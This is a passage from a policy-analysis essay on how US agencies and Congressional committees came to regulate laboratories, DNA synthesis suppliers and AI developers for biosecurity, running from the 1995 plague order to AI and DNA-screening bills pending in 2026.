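Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered better support for the claim in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Nuclear power had a favorable image in the United States while a single commission and a friendly congressional committee controlled it. As other committees, regulators and courts became involved, officials talked more about danger and less about progress, and the rules tightened. But opponents of nuclear power had sought out these other bodies, so the change in opinion partly caused the change in who was in charge.

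### The plague order of 1995

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit supplier in Maryland, sent them. Its staff became suspicious when he called to complain about the delivery time, and police later found the vials unopened in his car.

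Harris said he was researching defenses against an Iraqi biological attack. Owning plague bacteria was legal unless prosecutors could prove that he meant to use them as a weapon, so they charged him with fraud over the false order. He pleaded guilty to one count and received probation.

Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required HHS to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Under the CDC's rules, which took effect in April 1997, both the sender and the recipient of a listed agent had to register and to document each shipment. Section 511 also extended the biological weapons offense to attempts, threats and conspiracies.

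Police and prosecutors had handled the emergency, but the CDC received the new regulatory power. This counts against the idea that the agency leading the response decides who gets regulated. However, each agency got a remedy suited to its own work, with a broader criminal offense for the Justice Department and paperwork requirements on shipments for the CDC.

The evidence only partly explains which activities were regulated. A false order had exposed a weakness in how suppliers checked customers, and the transfer rules addressed it. But Harris had also shown that a private citizen could legally keep plague bacteria at home, and Congress did not prohibit this. A laboratory that already held a listed agent and never shipped it did not have to register.

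Other attacks also strongly influenced the timing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and the Oklahoma City bombing followed in April. The bombing was the main reason Congress passed a terrorism law, which included the rules on pathogens.

### The laws after the anthrax letters

Congress closed the possession gap in two steps while the FBI was still looking for the sender of the anthrax letters. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed in October 2001, added the lesser offense of possessing a biological agent without a reasonable peaceful purpose and barred certain people from handling select agents. The Justice Department had a proposal ready because it had been asking for a possession offense since 1999.

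The second law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002, created most of the modern select agent program. The main change was that laboratories had to register if they possessed or used a listed agent, even if they never shipped it. Existing holders had 90 days to tell the government what they had. The act also added the program's security standards and background checks, and gave the Agriculture Department part of the responsibility for running it.

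The FBI ran background checks for this system, a task it was already equipped for. HHS, which already had the transfer rules, got registration and inspection. To that extent, the agencies' existing tools shaped the result.

The law also imposed requirements unrelated to anthrax in the mail. Food companies had to register their facilities with the FDA, and water systems serving more than 3,300 people had to assess their vulnerability to attack. The bill's House sponsors, Billy Tauzin and John Dingell, led the Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees food and drinking water as well as public health. The committee's jurisdiction probably explains the food and water requirements better than anything the FBI or the CDC did during the emergency.

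The focus on laboratories was reasonable given the evidence. By late 2001 the FBI thought the sender might well be an American with laboratory experience, and scientists had identified the strain as one used in research. But the law would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, who had permission to handle anthrax. In July 2010, a few months after the Justice Department closed the case, President Obama ordered stricter reliability checks for staff who work with the most dangerous agents. The government changed the rules in response to the new evidence, but it still focused on laboratories.

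### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The 1996 and 2002 laws predate modern AI, so they cannot show whether an agency would choose between regulating laboratories and regulating AI models. The White House faced something closer to that choice in 2026.

In Executive Order 14292, from May 2025, President Trump told the White House science office to rewrite the government's policy on risky biological research. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and have serious consequences for society. The seven ways include helping the agent spread, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Scientists can still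 get federal money for research that merely has the potential to do these things, but only after an independent panel concludes that it falls outside the ban.

Three groups must comply: scientists who receive or apply for federal life sciences money, the institutions that receive it, and the agencies that provide it. Before applying, a scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. Institutions that might support such work must appoint a responsible official and a review committee of at least five experts. They must also report similar research they pay for privately. If a federally funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

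Each funding agency enforces the policy through its own grants and contracts, under plans that the White House must approve. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. A false statement could also lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act, because the government treats compliance as a condition of payment. The independent panel can audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work did not qualify.

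The policy generally covers computational work only when it leads towards the laboratory. If a scientist used an AI tool to design a virus and then proposed to make it, the proposal would need the same review as any other. For developments in AI and biology more broadly, the White House science office will convene agencies to monitor them (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

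The policy imposes no duties on AI developers as such. A company that took a federal life sciences grant would have to comply like any other recipient, and the policy counts bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, as a life science. But most developers of general-purpose models could ignore the policy, because they don't depend on research grants.

That seems to support the claim, since the officials regulated people they already funded. But it fits poorly with the idea of a single lead agency, because the White House wrote the policy, every agency that funds life sciences must enforce it, and no incident had put any of them in charge. The White House also acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require further legislation.

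The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of HHS, fits the claim better. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending its biosafety guidelines, which now cover genetically engineered material, to all biohazards. NIH was responding to a review of its own rules that began in 2025, but officials could plausibly turn to this draft after an attack because it would be nearly ready.

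### The November 2026 policy on DNA orders

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, under the same executive order. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA) only from certified suppliers. The requirements phase in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

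The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how certification works. A supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, using a screener that NIST has verified. The supplier must also check who its customers are, report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

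The penalties resemble those in the July policy: immediate loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility, and possible liability under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. These penalties don't affect a supplier that sells only to private customers, because neither it nor its customers receive federal research money.

The policy addresses AI indirectly. The White House considered how AI and biology are converging, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the policy does not prohibit a developer from releasing a tool that designs dangerous sequences. It might affect someone who then tries to order one of those sequences.

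NIST has most of the technical work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test suppliers' screening by trying to evade it. NIST also houses CAISI, the government's center for AI standards and testing, yet this policy targets companies that make DNA. This weakens the claim that an agency's tools determine whom it regulates. NIST's expertise in measurement and testing is useful for regulating either AI developers or DNA makers, so something else must have determined the choice between them.

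王's summary quotes several scientists on the policy's weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. He also worried about skilled people acting alone, who would not need federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that there are other ways to alter a pathogen and that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford considered mandatory checks real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry them out.

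The suspect in the example case probably would not have a federal grant, and if he ordered DNA at all, he could choose a supplier outside the system. The White House imposed its strictest duties on scientists with grants, who are not the most likely attackers, because it could reach them without a new law. This is the best evidence in the 2026 policies that the tools available to the government shape its rules. But the tool in this case was federal money, which belongs to the whole government and not just the lead agency.

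### How the June export order differs

The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 put the burden directly on an AI developer.

| | July research policy | November screening policy | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | White House | White House | Commerce |
| Enforced by | Agencies that fund life sciences | Agencies that fund life sciences, with NIST verifying the screening | Commerce, through its export-control bureau |
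| Who must comply | Federally funded scientists and institutions, and their funders | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anthropic |
| Main penalties | Loss of funding, ineligibility, possible fraud liability | Loss of funding, ineligibility, possible fraud liability | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Purely computational work | Allowed unless an entity of concern is involved | Not covered until someone orders or prints a sequence | Covered, because access to the models was the issue |
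| Duties for AI developers | None as developers | None as developers | Restrict foreign access |

The White House regulated biology through research grants, while Commerce regulated a model. This is not strong evidence that the lead agency decides who gets regulated, because the two measures dealt with different problems. Commerce was worried about hacking, and no laboratory or DNA supplier could have helped with that. A fair test would need two agencies to respond to the same biological incident.

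The order shows how the law an agency uses can affect the details of its response. An American could do as much harm as a foreigner with a way around Fable's safeguards, but Commerce restricted only foreigners because it was using export law. A department with a different statute would probably have asked for a fix to the safeguards, which Commerce eventually got.

Commerce, too, can regulate more than AI. After a biological attack, it could tighten its export controls on pathogens without restricting the AI model.

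### Did the target come before the agency?

The rival explanation is that evidence, existing proposals, lobbying and the president's preferences determine who gets regulated, and that politicians then choose an agency to suit that decision. John Kingdon set out much of the theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on several years of interviews with people working on federal health and transportation policy. He found that specialists develop solutions long before the public cares about the problem. When a crisis or a change of government creates an opening, they use it to promote those solutions.

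DNA screening, an idea that had existed for two decades by 2026, has followed this pattern closely. Scientists announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and companies started developing ways to prevent misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the practices that followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government.

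Its official owner changed several times:

1. HHS issued voluntary advice in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010).
2. ASPR, within HHS, published a broader version in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).
3. The White House science office made screening a condition of research funding in April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.
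4. The November 2026 policy kept the funding condition and gave NIST the job of setting standards and testing suppliers.

The lead agency does not seem to decide who gets regulated. Leadership moved from HHS to the White House and then partly to Commerce, but who was regulated hardly changed. The methods changed more. HHS gave advice, the White House used grants, and Commerce's NIST will test the screening software.

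The 2024 step came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which required reports from model developers and also produced a rule for people who buy DNA. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* quoted an official explanation that the rules would manage "risks potentially made worse by AI". Although the Trump and Biden administrations disagreed about much of AI policy, President Trump's AI Action Plan also treats screening as an important safeguard, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out.

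There is a good practical reason to screen DNA orders, since screening can stop a dangerous design whatever software produced it. It also works against people who don't use AI. The argument is weaker for an attacker who grows a natural pathogen, since he may not need synthetic DNA.

Industry also wanted these rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA companies, signed a June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A skeptic could say the AI companies were handing the problem to somebody else, as Gusfield described. The DNA companies had their own motive. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips screening may win the orders that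 careful suppliers turn away.

In the same month, however, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers should also have to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. Although it preferred a version it had helped to write, it was asking for rules on both industries, so the skeptical reading of the AI companies is too simple.

Presidential preference best explains the July policy, whose target was set before the agencies received their instructions. Trump ordered the policy long before anyone reported an AI-enabled attack, and it covered a kind of research that many of his supporters blamed for COVID-19. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as fulfilling a promise from his confirmation hearing.

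The last part of the rival explanation is that politicians choose the agency to fit the target. In the COVID-19 response, for example, the White House gave FEMA the operational lead after supply shortages had become a national problem. Senator Tom Cotton's screening bill would have the Secretary of Commerce regulate DNA suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill's sponsors knew whom they wanted to regulate and picked a department that had never run the select agent program.

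Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) argues that interest groups decide on their aims first and then look for a sympathetic agency. For example, when Congress was creating federal workplace safety rules, unions wanted the Labor Department to run them, while business groups wanted to keep much of the power elsewhere. This example also partly supports the claim that the lead agency decides who gets regulated, because neither side would have fought over the choice of agency if it made no difference.

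*Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*, in National Law Review, describes two bills from September 2026 that would give Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, new duties in biotechnology. One is mostly about protecting genetic data from malicious actors. With CISA in charge, biosecurity would be treated more like computer security.

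In the cases so far, the rival explanation better predicts who gets regulated, while the claim about agencies better predicts how they are regulated and how far the rules reach. However, none of these cases began with an attack in which an AI model had clearly helped.

### What would separate the two explanations

Dates are the easiest evidence to check. Researchers could compare proposals written before an incident with the rules adopted afterwards. If the text barely changed, the lead agency probably had little influence, as with the possession offense that the Justice Department wanted in 1999. The claim that the lead agency decides who gets regulated would look much stronger if, after an agency took charge, a target that nobody had proposed before appeared in its briefings and later in a bill.

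A change of lead partway through an incident would be even more useful, especially if the President made it for an unrelated reason, such as a vacancy or a quarrel. If the official description of the problem then changed with no new facts, that would be evidence of the agency's influence. A change prompted by a discovery would be harder to interpret. Suppose HHS ran the response to an unexplained outbreak for two weeks, until the FBI found a suspect with a long record of chats with an AI model and took over. Demands for AI rules would probably grow, but the same discovery would have put the FBI in charge and made the model important, so the timing alone would not show whether the agency or the evidence was responsible.

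*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines parallel work on screening in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. These governments have different agencies in charge but are considering the same target, which favors the rival explanation. However, they may be copying each other. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could spread US screening rules abroad, in which case the similarity would be weak evidence about the role of agencies.

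Internal records would help test Wilson's version, in which an agency avoids unwelcome tasks. They could show which options the lead agency dropped and the reasons it gave. If CAISI reported that a model had supplied the crucial help, and the lead agency left that finding out of its advice to Congress because it had no power over developers, the limits of its powers would have influenced who got regulated. If the agency passed the finding on and Congress still regulated DNA suppliers rather than developers, the decision would be explained by Congress and the people lobbying it.

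The example case could be a fairly clean test if the suspect had grown a natural pathogen, ordered no synthetic DNA and relied heavily on a chatbot. The FBI would be in charge, and the evidence would implicate the chatbot. If Congress then created new crimes for individuals, that would support the claim that the lead agency decides who gets regulated. If it imposed duties on developers, that would suggest it had followed the evidence. A law on DNA screening would be the clearest sign that Congress had adopted a ready-made proposal, because screening would not have stopped the suspect.

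## How Congress would assign lasting authority

After the example case, a rule that binds every large AI developer would probably need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service finds that even laboratories face no overarching biosafety or biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent program.

An agency could try to stretch an old law to cover AI, but the Supreme Court has made that riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress for rules of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A developer that sued over a broad new rule could cite both decisions.

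A regulatory statute also has to specify who will write the rules, and often does so in its definitions. In the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), "Secretary" means the Secretary of Commerce, so most of the duties later in the bill belong to that official. If the bill became law, a president could not give the job to HHS just because HHS had run the emergency well.

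### The committees behind each agency

Congress could choose any agency it liked, but its committees write most of the bills, and each committee oversees only some agencies.

| Agency or power | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| HHS | Energy and Commerce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) |
| FBI | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Homeland Security | Homeland Security; Transportation and Infrastructure for FEMA's disaster work | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
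| Commerce: NIST and CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Commerce: export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Commerce: new rules for companies | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |

These are the main committees, and their responsibilities overlap somewhat. For example, the intelligence committees also oversee part of the FBI's work, and the appropriations committees control every agency's budget.

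The committee that writes a law usually oversees the agency that enforces it, so a committee can lose influence to another if a new power goes to a different department. This matters less in the House, where Energy and Commerce covers both public health and interstate commerce and could give biosecurity powers to either HHS or the Commerce Department without losing oversight. The committee has also started work on the subject. Its oversight subcommittee heard testimony from Pannu (2025), *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, in December 2025. In the Senate, the choice of department would normally determine whether the HELP Committee or the Commerce Committee oversaw the program, so senators have more reason to fight over it.

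Committee leaders do resist giving up authority. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Semafor then reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

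After the September 11 attacks, the House used a temporary committee to assemble the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders answered to at least 88 committees and subcommittees. The House set up a permanent homeland security committee in 2005 despite opposition from several chairmen, but other committees kept much of their jurisdiction, including over FEMA's disaster work.

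### How wording decides where a bill goes

In the House, the Speaker sends each bill to a main committee on the parliamentarian's advice, and can also send it to other committees for the parts that concern them. The Senate normally sends a bill only to the committee responsible for its main subject. In both chambers, the parliamentarians look closely at the bill's text, including which existing law it would amend and what activity it would regulate.

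Sponsors draft bills with committee referral in mind. In 1963, supporters of a Senate bill against segregation in hotels and restaurants based it on Congress's power over interstate commerce. The bill therefore went to the Commerce Committee instead of the Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, James Eastland, was a segregationist.

Two House bills on DNA screening show that a bill's wording still affects which committee receives it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) would amend a research law and went to the Science Committee. The other bill, which would improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", went to Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). The choice of committee affects what a bill can do. The Science Committee oversees the agencies that fund research and set standards, so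 it is better suited to giving NIST more work than to creating a regulator that can impose penalties.

AI bills have gone to an even wider range of committees. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers went to Education and Workforce because it concerns employees. A bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices went to Oversight and Government Reform, which handles federal purchasing. In the example case, a bill that created a crime of using AI to plan an attack would almost certainly go to Judiciary, which has little reason to set up a testing program for AI models.

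David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) argues that committees have gained much of their jurisdiction through referrals of bills that members write on subjects no committee clearly controls. Each referral becomes a precedent for the next. If he is right, the first serious AI bills could influence which committee, and so which agency, handles the subject for decades.

A broad bill can be referred to too many committees. The unofficial tracker congress.wiki (2025) shows that one bill went to twelve House committees in September 2025 and had moved no further. Sponsors therefore have a good reason to write narrow bills about one industry and one agency. This is probably one reason the rules for laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI developers stay separate, even when the same incident involves all three.

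Even a bill sent to the right committee may not get a hearing. The *Letter Calling for an Hearing on H.R.5747* (2026) asks House leaders and the heads of the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up a bill on illegal laboratories. Party leaders can get around a slow committee by attaching a bill to one that Congress has to pass. In November, members of both parties were trying to attach limits on AI chip exports to the annual defense bill. An attack would make attaching a bill much easier, and the agency named in whatever text was ready might get the lead role with little debate.

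### Why the stockpile moved twice

Congress has already tried moving a biodefense program to a new department after an attack. The CDC had been building what became the Strategic National Stockpile since 1999. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 transferred it to the new Department of Homeland Security, which took over in March 2003. Congress wanted the federal government's main resources for responding to terrorism under one department.

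The transfer to Homeland Security split the stockpile program. Homeland Security got the budget and the power to order shipments, but HHS still decided what to buy and CDC staff still ran the stockpile daily. In early 2004, less than a year after the transfer, the Bush administration asked to move the program back. Congress agreed in the Project BioShield Act, which President Bush signed that July. The return gave the money and the responsibility to HHS, which had the medical experts and was already doing most of the work.

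Homeland Security kept a role that suited it better, deciding under the BioShield law which threats are serious enough to justify buying new treatments. HHS then buys the treatments.

Congress could make the same mistake with AI if it gave Homeland Security power over model developers but left CAISI's testers at Commerce. Homeland Security would then be responsible for decisions that depended on Commerce's experts. The stockpile is an imperfect guide, though, because it is a store of medicine and the AI rules would apply to companies.

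### Which agencies the current bills name

The bills below differ widely in their requirements, but the agency each names and the people it would regulate show where lasting authority might go. The status column gives the latest news as of early December 2026, and none of the bills seems to have become law.

| Bill | Agency | Who would have new duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Commerce, with NIST | DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines | In Senate Commerce; not passed by mid-November |
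| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | NIST | NIST itself | Passed the House; apparently in Senate Commerce since July |
| Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10569, S. 5502) | Homeland Security | The department itself | Introduced in September; no later action reported |
| Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568, S. 5522) | CISA | Mainly CISA | Introduced in September; no later action reported |
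| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce | Large AI model developers | In House Energy and Commerce and House Science; sponsor revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security | Companies with the most expensive AI systems | In House Homeland Security |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with NSA reviewing models | Developers of powerful AI models | Introduced in November; in House Energy and Commerce and House Intelligence |
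| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | AI developers | Introduced in both chambers in September |

None of these bills would make HHS or the FBI the main regulator, although one or both would probably lead the response to an attack. The bills name Commerce most often, for DNA suppliers as well as AI developers. The House passed the NIST standards bill, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, but that bill is one of the mildest. It would authorize $5 million a year for NIST through 2031, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

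The two bills from September 2026 are narrower than their titles suggest. Starks (2026) reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* that biotechnology has no critical infrastructure designation of its own. According to the National Law Review, one bill would have Homeland Security plan how to protect the biotechnology industry within the existing sectors. Neither bill would have CISA screen DNA orders or test AI models.

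Committee membership may help explain why the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce so much authority. Four of the bill's six original sponsors sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), and an under secretary of Commerce would write the detailed rules. The bill went to that committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). But Commerce also has the government's main civilian AI testers, so the sponsors could have chosen it on the merits.

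The bills also differ on who could stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security, which would first have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress passed both without changes, two departments could give the same company conflicting orders.

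Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Under that draft, only Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would prevent conflicting orders and would probably rule out another letter like the one that shut down Fable. Anthropic would benefit from that, but having to convince a judge is also a reasonable protection against a Secretary acting on weak evidence. The risk would have to be as large as the California and New York reporting laws require, so the example case might qualify only if investigators thought other users could cause much more harm.

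The American AI Security Act comes closest to addressing the problem in the example case. It would require the NSA to check whether a model could help with biological weapons before the model is released, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA has no obvious expertise in biology, which would matter more for these checks than for its current work on cyber tests.

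All these bills will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless they pass first. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before then. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but President Trump could veto their bills.

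DNA screening may have better prospects because it has bipartisan support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, wants sponsors to merge the Senate bill with H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the new Congress. Under this proposal, Commerce would write the rules for all suppliers, including those whose customers receive no federal money.

### Should one agency handle biosecurity?

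Some reformers think Congress should stop dividing these powers among departments. NTI has proposed a national agency for bioscience and biotechnology governance, covering risks to people, animals and plants. It argues that scattered policies leave gaps in research oversight and slow innovation. A laboratory can now face HHS and Agriculture Department rules on pathogens, conditions from whichever agency funds its research, and NIST standards for the DNA it buys. A single agency could take over much of this oversight, and Congress would know which agency was responsible for any failure.

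The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act includes a more cautious version. The White House science office would have 90 days to review every federal biosecurity and biosafety power and plan how to make oversight work better. It would then tell Congress which powers to combine and whether that would require a new body. The bill describes DNA screening as a stopgap, so Commerce might have the job for only a few years.

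Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, a more limited proposal, would create an independent board that could block federal funding for dangerous research. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which also handles government organization, approved a version in 2024. The board would make safety decisions independently of the agencies that want to fund the work, but it would have no power over private research.

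The traditional defense of divided powers is that overlap provides a backup. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make government more reliable, much as a second engine makes an aircraft safer. If one agency is short of staff or has a weak leader, another may notice the danger. Understaffing is a realistic concern here, since the White House pandemic office stood empty for a year.

Overlapping authority helps only if an agency acts, and neither the FBI nor the CDC tested the vials at Reedley. A single agency would have found it harder to leave the problem to another agency, but it might also have made the same mistake, with no other agency to correct it.

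Another problem with NTI's plan is that the new agency would both serve as an "innovation hub" and improve oversight. Congress once gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics complained that the commission was too close to the industry, and Congress split it up in 1974. A biotechnology agency could face the same conflict unless Congress kept its safety decisions separate from its efforts to help companies grow.

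Congress would also have to decide which committees would give up their current programs. A full merger would affect at least the committees that oversee HHS, Commerce, agriculture and federal research. The Science Committee has recently shown more interest in biosecurity. In September 2026 its chairman and a subcommittee chairman asked three research agencies whether they needed new legal powers for biosecurity, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the committee next, has made AI one of her priorities, as FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports.

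A partial merger seems more sensible. Laboratories and DNA suppliers deal with many of the same customers and pathogens, so one agency could write the rules for both and inspect them. Moving the FBI's investigators or the CDC's doctors would help much less, because they also need their colleagues for ordinary crimes and outbreaks. The stockpile's brief transfer to Homeland Security is a good reason to move experts and legal powers together, or to leave both where they are.

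Even a complete merger of biosecurity powers might not settle who regulates AI developers. The new agency NTI proposes would coordinate with CAISI on AI, and NTI separately asks Congress to give CAISI at least $8 million a year for work on AI and biology. In the example case, the new agency could investigate how the suspect got his materials and tighten the rules for suppliers, but Commerce, or whichever department Congress put in charge of AI, would still have to deal with the company whose model advised him.
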